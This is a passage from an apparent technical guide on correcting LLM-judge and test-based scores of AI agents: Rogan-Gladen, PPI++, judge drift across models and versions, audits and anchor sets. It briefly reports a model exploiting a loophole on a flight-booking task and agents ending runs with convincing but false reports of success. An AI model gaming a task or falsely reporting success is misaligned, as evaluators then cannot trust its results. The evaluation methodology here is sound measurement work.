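An evaluator can avoid relying on old error rates by having people label a random sample of the new model's runs. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) then takes the scorer's pass rate on the unlabelled runs and subtracts the amount by which the scorer overstated success on the labelled ones. If the scorer passes 62% of the labelled runs and people pass 52%, PPI subtracts ten percentage points from the scorer's pass rate on the unlabelled runs.

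Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, to this method:

θ = *y* + λ × (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₗ).

Here *y* is the success rate that people found in the labelled sample, *p*ᵤ is the engine's pass rate on the unlabelled runs, and *p*ₗ is its pass rate on the labelled ones. The difference between the two pass rates indicates whether the sample happened to contain more successes than the other runs, and λ sets how much to adjust for that. The formula uses only the human labels when λ = 0 and is the original PPI when λ = 1.

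Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 new runs, chosen at random, and find 104 successes, a rate of 0.52. The engine passed 124 of these 200 runs (62%) and 476 of the other 800 (59.5%), so the labeled runs seem to have a slightly higher success rate than the rest. Original PPI gives an estimate of 0.52 + (0.595 − 0.62) = 0.495. PPI++ with a weight of 0.5 halves the adjustment and gives 0.5075.

The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts follow the true outcomes. With *n* unlabelled and *m* labelled runs, it is

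λ = [*n*/(*n* + *m*)] × *J* × θ(1 − θ) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

For the invented engine, the weight is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.24 = 0.5. If J falls towards zero, so does the weight, and the PPI++ estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. In practice, the evaluator estimates the weight from the data.

### Comparing the methods

The table gives the margin of error, in percentage points, for a 95% interval when half of the 1,000 new runs succeed and the evaluator has 200 labels. The last column is for a more accurate scorer, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.95.

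| Method | Source of the 200 labels | Invented engine | Better engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Old records (80 successes, 120 failures) | ±10.1 | ±4.9 |
| Human labels alone | New model's runs | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| PPI | New model's runs | ±6.9 | ±4.6 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | New model's runs | ±5.8 | ±4.1 |

An evaluator would do better to ignore the invented engine and label 200 of the new runs than to correct the engine's 1,000 verdicts with 200 old labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 before the Rogan-Gladen correction can beat the same number of human labels on new runs, even when the engine scores an unlimited number of runs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate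 enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences.

With the invented engine, original PPI is no more precise than human labels alone, because the engine's mistakes add as much noise as its verdicts remove. With a worse engine, it can be less precise than the labels alone, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the weight in PPI++ to prevent this. With the invented engine, PPI++ is as precise with 200 human labels as an evaluator would be with 286 labels and no engine.

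Even if Rogan-Gladen used the same 200 labels from the new model's runs, its margin would be about 10.6 points. The method uses the labels only to estimate the engine's error rates, not as direct evidence of how often the new model succeeds. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance, followed by PPI and then Rogan-Gladen, when samples are large, the methods use the same labels and the engine is imperfect.

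Chen and colleagues tested PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models. The average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. With Rogan-Gladen it was 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the possible range.

Rogan-Gladen's advantage over PPI++ is that it can reuse labels across models. To evaluate five new models with 200 labels each, PPI++ needs 1,000 labels, while Rogan-Gladen can reuse the original 200 if the scorer's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that an evaluator needs some labels from each model to check whether the error rates have changed, so the saving is smaller than these numbers suggest.

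*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists conditions for using PPI++, including that the labelled and unlabelled runs must be comparable and that the data used for the estimate must not have influenced the engine. Labelling a random sample of the new runs satisfies the first condition, and freezing the engine before labelling satisfies the second. The audit of new verdicts can supply these labels without extra labelling, as long as the evaluator uses only the randomly sampled part of the audit.

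Applying PPI to old records instead can give the wrong answer even if the engine's error rates haven't changed. In the 200 old records, the engine passed 54% and people passed 40%, so PPI would subtract 14 points from the new pass rate of 60%, giving 46%. But the true rate in this example is 50%, and at that rate the engine overstates success by only 10 points. Fiedler shows that removing this bias requires a weight of 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Here J is 0.60, so the corrected rate is 0.40 + (0.60 − 0.54)/0.60 = 0.50.

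### When correction makes the result worse

Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. If an engine's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, J is 0.20. With the same 200 labelled records and 1,000 new runs, a corrected rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of 38 percentage points. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner, which found that the corrected rate can have a larger average squared error than the raw rate.

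This can happen even with a fairly good engine if its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. When 75% of runs succeed, the invented engine wrongly fails 7.5% of all runs and wrongly passes another 7.5%, so its pass rate is right on average and correction can only add noise. With 200 labels and 1,000 new runs, the raw score has a smaller expected error than the corrected score whenever the true rate is between about 63% and 88%. The raw score's interval would still be too narrow at most of these rates.

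Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of correction with few labels. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, 31 of whom tested negative. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If one more of those 32 people had tested positive, the corrected rate would have been below zero.

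A corrected rate below zero or above one means the pass rate and the error rates are incompatible. The invented engine should pass between 30% and 90% of any large set of runs. If it passes 25%, the formula gives −8%. This may be because the measured specificity of 0.70 is too low by chance, or because the engine behaves differently on the new runs. Reporting the result as zero, as the software from Lee and colleagues does, hides the incompatibility unless the evaluator also reports the original negative figure.

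Wrong error rates can also produce a plausible but wrong estimate. Suppose the new model's failures are easier to spot, so the engine's specificity on its runs is 0.85, but the evaluator still uses 0.70. If the model succeeds on 600 of 1,000 tasks, the engine passes 540 of the successes and 60 of the 400 failures, giving a raw score of 60%. That score is correct, but the correction lowers it to 50%.

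Applying one model's error rates to another can strengthen a false conclusion about which model is better. Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and applied the error rates measured on Qwen's answers to both. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but it was 12.7 points behind in the raw scores and 33 points behind in the corrected scores, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. PPI++, using labeled answers from both models, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

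Correcting every model's score with the same error rates can't change the models' order. It widens the gap between two models by a factor of 1/J, but the uncertainty grows at least as much, so a doubtful difference stays doubtful. Using separate error rates for each model can make the order more or less accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots 100 times, each time using a different random 10% of the human votes as labels. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never gave the correct order, while the corrected scores did in 37% of the trials. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the correct order in 86% of the trials, and correction reduced this to 46%. When 40% of the votes were used as labels, correction instead raised GPT-4.1's rate from 61% to 75%.

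### Individual verdicts stay wrong

The correction in the worked example lowers the number of successes from 600 to 500, but the scorer made about 200 mistakes. It wrongly passed 150 runs and wrongly failed 50, and these errors partly cancel in the total. All 200 verdicts are still wrong after the correction, and the formula can't be used to find them.

The error rates show how far to trust each kind of verdict. If the corrected rate of 50% is right, the engine's precision on these runs is 75% (450 of its 600 passes are correct), and 87.5% of its fails are correct (350 of 400). These are averages, so a particular pass may be much more or less reliable than 75%.

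An evaluator can use the corrected total to report that about half the runs succeeded, but not to list the tasks the model solved, choose successful runs to train another model on, or decide whether one alarming run completed a dangerous task. For those purposes, someone has to read the runs or score them with a more accurate scorer.

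## Does an engine calibrated on old models work on new ones?

The Rogan-Gladen correction applies error rates from old records to a new model's runs. Those rates can change even if the engine and the tasks stay the same, because they depend on what the model's successes and failures look like.

Suppose a new model succeeds on 500 of 1,000 tasks, and its failures are more convincing than those in the old records. The invented engine still has a sensitivity of 0.90, but its specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. It passes 450 of the successes and 250 of the failures, a pass rate of 70%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the change estimates the success rate as (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.67. The simple 95% interval is 0.57 to 0.76, which excludes the true rate of 0.50.

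Nobody can detect the mistake from the verdicts alone, because a model that really succeeded on 67% of tasks, with the old error rates, would also have a pass rate of 70%. Somebody has to label some of the new runs to tell these two cases apart.

The correction can also exaggerate a false difference between models. An older model with a true rate of 50% and the old error rates would have a pass rate of 60% and a corrected rate of 50%. The new model is no better, but it leads by 10 points in the raw scores and by 17 points after correction. Fiedler derives a formula for this error:

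error in the corrected rate = [θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity] / *J*.

Here θ is the new model's true success rate and *J* comes from the old records. In the example, the error is (0.50 × 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.17. If *J* were 0.30, the same change in specificity would cause an error of 0.33.

### Why the error rates change

Stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge each other's solutions without an answer key. They measured specificity, the share of wrong solutions a judge rejects, only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the strong and weak models were failing on the same problems. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.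 Belonging to the same family as the judge may have contributed to Qwen3-32B's lower figure, but specificity fell similarly for nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas.

Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to catch. Strong models might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looked sound. When the researchers had another language model check for surface errors, it found fewer in the stronger models' solutions.

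Sensitivity can also change, since judges in the same study recognised fewer correct solutions on harder problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the answers. In 39.1% of the wrongly rejected solutions to hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. A new model that solves tasks the judge can't solve may therefore get too little credit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that each judge underrated models more accurate than itself. Each judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own provider, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

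A judge can therefore be too lenient with a stronger model's failures and too strict with its successes. Which effect is larger depends on the judge and the tasks, so an evaluator can't safely assume that a stronger model's score is too high or too low.

A better judge may help, and it may not have to be as capable as the model it scores. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking advanced mathematics step by step, three models checked their own solutions, and the share of steps they checked correctly was consistently higher than the share they had solved correctly. This doesn't show that error rates measured on an older model still apply to a newer one. Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's advantage over a much smaller judge shrank as the models being judged became stronger. Both judges and the models they score have improved since that study.

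Rules and tests have a different weakness. They may count a new way of succeeding as a failure. The WebArena rule that accepts only the name of the park would lose sensitivity if a new model tended to answer in full sentences. Opus 4.5's use of a loophole on the flight-booking task also reduced sensitivity, even though the evaluation's rules had not changed.

A new model's writing style also matters. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) note in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality. If a new model writes longer reports, the judge may pass more of its successes and more of its failures. They stress that this can happen even when the prompts are identical, so keeping the tasks fixed does not prevent it.

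Old records can give some warning. If specificity has fallen with each stronger model, it will probably be lower still for the next one.

### One model's error rates applied to another

Fiedler first used simulations to study what happens when two models share one set of error rates. The true difference between the models was always five points, and the judge had equal sensitivity and specificity. In one series, Fiedler varied the judge's overall quality but kept its *J* 0.05 higher for the second model. The shared Rogan-Gladen correction gave intervals that missed the true difference too often even with a moderately good judge, and they missed it more often as *J* fell.

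In the other series, the judge's *J* was 0.30 for the first model and gradually increased for the second. Once the gap in *J* reached 0.30, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++, which uses labels from each model, stayed close to 95% coverage in both series. The simulations satisfied the assumptions behind PPI++, so they tested it under conditions that favor it.

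Fiedler then used real answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered 717 biology questions and 1,290 mathematics questions. The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true outcomes. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

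For the shared correction, Fiedler treated Qwen as an existing model with labels and Gemma as a new model without them. An evaluator who has only old records is in the same position. The table gives estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
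| Rogan-Gladen with Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Rogan-Gladen with each model's own error rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +0.142 (+0.090 to +0.195) | −0.007 (−0.050 to +0.034) |

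In biology, the judge's *J* was 0.382 on Qwen's answers and 0.094 on Gemma's, and the interval for Gemma included zero. Labelling some of Gemma's answers would have shown that the judge could barely distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

Most of the difference was in sensitivity. The judge wrongly failed about 25% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 1% of Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, wrongly failed the same share of Gemma's correct answers, so the cause may be how Gemma wrote them more than which judge scored them.

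Using Gemma's own error rates removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. Doubling the labels for PPI++ narrowed the interval but hardly changed its overestimate of Gemma's lead, so both intervals excluded the true value. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled questions, and Gemma probably did better on those than on the rest by chance.

The mathematics case is more worrying because the usual warning sign, a clear difference in the judge's *J* between the models, was missing. *J* was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero, so an evaluator might have considered it safe to share the error rates. Although the two models were practically equal, the shared correction gave Qwen a nine-point lead, with an interval that excluded a tie. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, the *J* values were even closer (0.642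 and 0.671), but the shared correction still wrongly favoured Qwen, by 5.7 points.

The separate error rates were more informative. This table shows Mistral Large's figures for Gemma minus its figures for Qwen. It also includes engineering, another subject in the study.

| Subject | Sensitivity | Specificity | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.242 (−0.307 to −0.179) | −0.047 (−0.201 to +0.103) | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
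| Mathematics | −0.060 (−0.099 to −0.021) | −0.060 (−0.186 to +0.070) | −0.119 (−0.253 to +0.016) |
| Engineering | +0.055 (−0.052 to +0.162) | −0.159 (−0.245 to −0.073) | −0.104 (−0.245 to +0.038) |

In mathematics, the drop in sensitivity was clear, but combining it with the much noisier specificity hid it. In engineering, specificity was clearly lower for Gemma, though a rise in sensitivity partly offset this. The shared correction in engineering turned a true lead of 1.2 points into an apparent lead of 20.8.

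The correction can fail even when *J* stays the same. If the invented engine's sensitivity fell to 0.80 and its specificity rose to 0.80, *J* would still be 0.60. A model with a true rate of 50% would have a pass rate of 50%, but the old correction would reduce it to 33%. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as *J*.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and some of the judges' *J* values were very low, so the size of the errors may not carry over to agents and better judges. But *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem when a fixed judge scores successive versions of an agent. Applying the judge's error rates from the previous version to the new one made comparisons worse on every dataset in the study. The paper recommends labelling a random sample from each release.

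### A test for reusing calibration

Landesberg and Narayan propose checking whether an old calibration still works before relying on it. Their method is for judges that give numerical scores, and it has four steps:

1. Label some responses from an existing model and fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the expected label.
2. Label a sample of the new model's responses. The researchers suggest about 50 to 200.
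3. Subtract the curve's prediction from each new label. The difference is the *residual*.
4. Test whether the average residual is zero.

If the average is zero, the curve gives the right overall score for the new model. If it isn't, the evaluator either fits a new curve with labels from that model or declines to report an absolute score.

The researchers tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the curve on responses by Llama 3.3 70B and tried it on four other set-ups. The curve passed for a second run of the same model, for the same model with a different system prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version instructed to give poor and confusing answers. The average residual there was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the curve overrated those answers. That version still ranked last despite its inflated score, so the order was correct.

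The labels in this experiment were scores from GPT-5, a more expensive judge, so the experiment measures how well one judge predicts another. The one failure came from a deliberately unhelpful assistant, an extreme case that is easier to detect than a new model whose failures are slightly more convincing. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 6.5 points, and the test detected this too.

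The test needs to be adjusted for a pass-or-fail engine. In the invented engine's old records, 67% of the runs it passed and 9% of the runs it failed were true successes. Suppose a new model succeeds on 50% of tasks instead of 40%, and the engine's error rates stay the same. The engine passes 60% of the new model's runs, so the old percentages predict a success rate of 0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.09, or about 44%. The average residual is +0.06, and with enough labels the engine would fail the test even though its error rates haven't changed.

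Landesberg and Narayan found this weakness in their own method, which was off by 14 points when they changed the share of successes in the calibration data to 30% or 70%. Rogan-Gladen stayed within one point. An evaluator can avoid the problem by subtracting the Rogan-Gladen estimate from the success rate people find in the same sample. In the example where specificity falls to 0.50, people would find about 50% and the old correction would predict 67%, so the average residual would be −0.17.

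### Stated probabilities in a new domain

Some engines report a probability of success instead of a verdict, and evaluators can adjust these probabilities on old records too. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether such adjustments work in a new domain. Eight judges scored answers in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. The researchers fitted each adjustment in one domain and applied it in another, giving 448 combinations of judge, old domain and new domain.

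The error measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number. Platt scaling uses two numbers, so it can also shift all the probabilities up or down.

| Adjustment | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, old domain | −0.147 (−0.231 to −0.081) | 13% |
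| Platt scaling, old domain | −0.052 (−0.149 to +0.005) | 34% |
| Platt scaling plus a correction for a changed success rate | +0.023 (−0.050 to +0.088) | 49% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 (−0.254 to −0.097) | 9% |

Old labels therefore helped on average with the two simpler methods, though the evidence for Platt scaling is weak. They helped partly because the original probabilities were so poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5.

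Platt scaling from an old domain did more harm with better judges. It worsened the average score by 0.018 for four stronger open models and by 0.052 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using sixteen labels from the new domain improved Claude's score by 0.052 and made none of its 56 cases worse. The Claude results cover only one judge, and each test had 24 items.

Afrin and Shihab found that a similar success rate in both sets is a poor guide to whether evaluators can skip the new labels. The correlation between the gap in success rates and the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

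They also prove that no method can guarantee good probabilities from unlabelled data alone. Suppose the judge cannot tell the new runs apart, and either 25% or 75% of them are successes. It must assign the same probability in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

### Auditing the new model's runs

In the simplest audit, reviewers label a random sample of all the new model's runs, both passes and fails, under the same conditions as the old records.

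If the evaluator instead samples equal numbers of engine passes and engine fails, the results need weighting, as they did for the old records. In the example where specificity falls to 0.50, the engine passes 700 runs, including 250 failures, and fails 300, also including 250 failures. A sample of 100 passes and 100 fails will contain about 36 failures that the engine passed and 83 that it failed. Dividing 83 by 119 gives a specificity of 0.70, which matches the old figure and hides the drop. Weighting the passes by 0.7 and the fails by 0.3, their shares of all runs, gives the correct 0.50. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore requires the evaluator to know each run's chance of entering the audit.

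Next, the evaluator compares the new sensitivity and specificity with the old ones. The table shows roughly how often a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect a drop in the invented engine's specificity, if half the sampled runs are failures and the old specificity was estimated from 120 labelled failures.

| New runs labelled | Drop from 0.70 to 0.50 | Drop from 0.70 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
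| 50 | 45% | 16% |
| 100 | 68% | 24% |
| 200 | 87% | 34% |
| 400 | 95% | 45% |

The smaller drop would still make a true rate of 50% appear to be 58%. Even with unlimited new labels, the test would miss this drop about a third of the time, because the old specificity is uncertain.

A test that finds no significant change is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose the engine rejects 65 of 100 failures in the new sample. That is five points below the old rate of 0.70, but the interval for the change runs from a 17-point drop to a 7-point rise. A 17-point drop would inflate the corrected rate by about 14 points. The evaluator should decide in advance how large an error is acceptable for the claim, and reuse the old rates only if the whole interval stays within that limit.

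There are three possible decisions:

- **Pool** the old and new labels if the error rates are demonstrably close enough. The combined labels give more precise error rates for the Rogan-Gladen correction.
- **Recalibrate** with the new labels alone if the rates have changed or the comparison is inconclusive. With a random sample, the evaluator can use PPI++.
- **Withhold** the numerical claim if the new labels can't support it either.

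Pooling old and new labels requires more evidence than most evaluators will have. If an error of five points is acceptable at a success rate of 50%, the invented engine's specificity can change by at most six points, even if its sensitivity stays the same. But with 120 old failures, the old specificity alone has a margin of error of about eight points, so no number of new labels could show that the change is small enough.

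Recalibration is usually the better choice. With human labels on 200 randomly chosen runs from the new model, PPI++ would estimate its success rate with a margin of error of about 6.4 points, even though the scorer's specificity has fallen to 0.50. The human labels alone would give a margin of 6.9 points. The old correction would give a biased estimate with a margin of nearly 10 points.

Withholding a claim makes sense when the sample is too small to support it. With 30 labels, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, and the engine can't reduce it much if its *J* on the new runs is low. The evaluator might still report which of two models did better, but only if the gap between them is larger than any plausible difference in the engine's errors on the two. Fiedler warns against choosing whichever method gives the most favourable estimate and recommends weakening the claim instead.

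### What a small audit can miss

A small sample may contain no examples of a rare problem. If 1% of a model's runs end with a convincing but false report of success, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 50 has a 61% chance. Missing these runs hardly affects an estimate of the overall success rate, but it matters a great deal for a claim that the model never produces such reports.

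Errors can also cancel out, so the engine's average error rates can stay the same even if it has become more lenient on coding tasks and stricter on writing tasks. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the judge's scores into ten bands and checking the residuals in each, but 200 labels leave only 20 per band. An audit of that size can be large enough to check the average but too small to check each type of task.

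Reviewers are more likely to share the engine's mistakes when a model's failures are more persuasive, and more labels won't reduce that risk. Zhou and colleagues could measure the fall in specificity because they had an answer key. Reviewers without one might have accepted many of the same wrong solutions, and an audit would then have shown little change. Running the code or inspecting the system's final state gives reviewers a check that doesn't depend on how well the model argues.

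## What must be repeated when the engine itself changes?

An evaluator can freeze only the parts of an engine that they control. The judge model often runs on the servers of another company, which can update the model without changing its name, or withdraw it. The engine may then change even though nobody on the evaluation team has edited a rule.

The software that runs a judge can also affect its verdicts. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, kept a small model's weights fixed and changed only how the software ran it on 3,380 mathematics, knowledge and programming questions. One change saved memory by storing the model's intermediate results at lower precision. Compared with a run on the ordinary set-up, 63 answers went from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong. Accuracy hardly changed, so checking only the total would have missed these differences. Rane's model was answering questions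 rather than judging, but judges run on the same kind of software.

Other parts of the engine can change too:

- **Prompt template.** This wraps the evaluator's prompt in the format the model expects, and a software update can alter it.
- **Parser.** This code extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. In a pilot for Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the parser could not read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, so a better parser could have moved the score without any change in the judge.
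- **Test environment.** Jarmak warns that stored environments disappear and software libraries change, so an old patch may fail tests that it used to pass.

### What the old labels can still check

A changed engine often doesn't require new labels. Reference labels describe the records, so the evaluator can run the new engine on the same labelled records and recalculate its sensitivity and specificity. New labels are needed when the model under test is new, because nobody has judged its runs.

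| What changed | Check using old records | Reason to collect new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model or serving software | Score the labelled records again | The team has already tuned the engine on them |
| Prompt or template | Score the labelled records again | Someone wrote the new wording after reading them |
| Parser | Run it on the judge's stored replies | Someone repaired it using the same replies |
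| Tests, libraries or environment | Run the tests again on stored patches | New tests cover behaviour that reviewers never assessed |
| Definition of success | Rescoring can't check this | The old labels follow the old definition |

Rescoring works only if the record contains everything the new engine needs. A checker that inspects the state of a phone, for example, can't rescore a run from its transcript alone. If the evaluator sampled records by the old engine's verdicts, they should keep the original sampling weights, because those describe how the records entered the sample.

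### An audit of twelve essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides detailed evidence from essay scoring of how much a new judge version can matter. The study used 2,377 essays and 12 judges from four providers, with each judge scoring each essay three times. Of these essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were English essays from a public collection called ASAP. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider cut off access partway through the study.

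The audit is a single-author preprint, and its results may not carry over to judges of agent runs. Sunkavalli preregistered it, writing down the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data, though the evidence for that timing comes from the author's own version records.

Judges with similar correlations to human scores can still score the same essays very differently. On the ENEM essays, all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters, but the gap between the judges doesn't depend on the human scores.

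On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% for two trained people. A range across 11 judges is naturally wider than a gap between two people, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much on a measure of spread that allows for this.

The audit also made five comparisons between an older and a newer judge on the ENEM essays:

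| Change of judge | Average shift, in points | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts were statistically significant under the preregistered test, and they went in both directions. The correlation never changed by more than 0.03. Because all the judges ran on one hosted platform, a shift could come from the model, the serving software or both.

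Two preregistered hypotheses failed. One was that correcting for harshness would change which judges agreed best with people, as measured by weighted kappa. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could easily have missed smaller effects.

The other failed hypothesis was "silent drift", the idea that an update would change a judge's harshness but not its weighted kappa. In four of the five comparisons, weighted kappa clearly changed too. It fell from 0.36 to 0.25 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, so an evaluator tracking kappa would have had a warning sign that was absent from the correlation.

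Sunkavalli also measured halo, a rater's tendency to let an overall impression influence separate sub-scores. The preregistered comparison suggested that judges had more halo than trained human raters (an average of 0.264 against 0.148), but it used Portuguese essays for the judges and English ones for the humans. In a later check, both groups scored the same English essays on the same traits, and the result reversed. The median judge had a halo of 0.19 on one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other set, against 0.53 and 0.59. The human figures had also changed a lot between the two analyses, so Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

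### Remedies tested after registration

The registered plan did not include the tests of remedies. In one, Sunkavalli used essays with human scores to estimate each judge's average harshness and then subtracted it. This reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) from 191 points to 160 with 100 essays, and to 167 with only ten. A straight-line adjustment reduced the error to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores overfitted and reduced it only to 178.

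The remaining errors matter when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. Adjusting its scores for its average harshness cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%, so it was still wrong about 26% of essays.

On average, correcting Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately, using 100 essays for each, removed the false 133-point decline. In a single use, the remaining error was usually within 13 points. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect among six cheap judges.

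### Anchor sets and the size of a shift

Nagl describes how exam boards detect changes in human markers by mixing in scripts whose scores are already known. An *anchor set*, a fixed set of labelled records that the evaluator rescores at intervals, does the same for a scoring engine. Since the records never change, a lasting change in their scores must come from the engine.

Sunkavalli tested how many essays such a set needs by comparing the scores that two versions of a judge gave to each essay. With 20 essays, the comparison detected four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

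The score difference between versions varies from essay to essay. Its standard deviation was 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of judges. Even at 47, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 47/√20, or 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors from zero. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 and the same shift is about four standard errors from zero. Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many records.

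*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found a similar pattern when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge. The replacement changed average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor with 50 anchor records detected the change in 7% of trials. With 200 records, scored more often, it detected the change in every trial on one dataset and in 83% of trials on another.

Checking more often raises more false alarms if the evaluator runs an ordinary significance test every time. In Li's study, a test at the 5% level, repeated after each new anchor score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences where nothing had changed. Li used a test designed for continuous checking, which raised a false alarm in about 3% of them. An evaluator who checks only before each release can instead fix the number of checks in advance and set a stricter threshold for each one.

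A few changed verdicts don't prove that the engine has changed, because judges are inconsistent even with the same version and the least random settings. Ayyagari had four judges each score the same answers ten times and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed between runs, depending on the judge.

The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the old engine's results differ when the same set-up is run again. Rane found that one pair of runs is too few to measure this and recommends at least three runs. Across three restarts of an unchanged set-up, pairs of runs differed on 25 to 62 questions. A check that used only the pair with the fewest differences as its baseline rejected the third run, although nothing had changed. Rules and tests may not need repeats, since Rane's graders gave identical results when they rescored 10,140 stored answers.

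### Different changes need different repairs

An average shift doesn't show whether the new judge also ranks records differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three open models on machine learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change and match each to an action:

- If scores move up or down but the order stays much the same, adjust the scores using the anchors.
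- If the order changes by more than the judge's usual inconsistency, rescore the records or keep the old judge.
- If the judge stops distinguishing good records from bad ones, don't use it.

The last of these happened when Mistral Small 3.1 became 3.2. The new version gave 93% of ordinary proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one. An evaluator who read only its explanations might have thought it was working normally.

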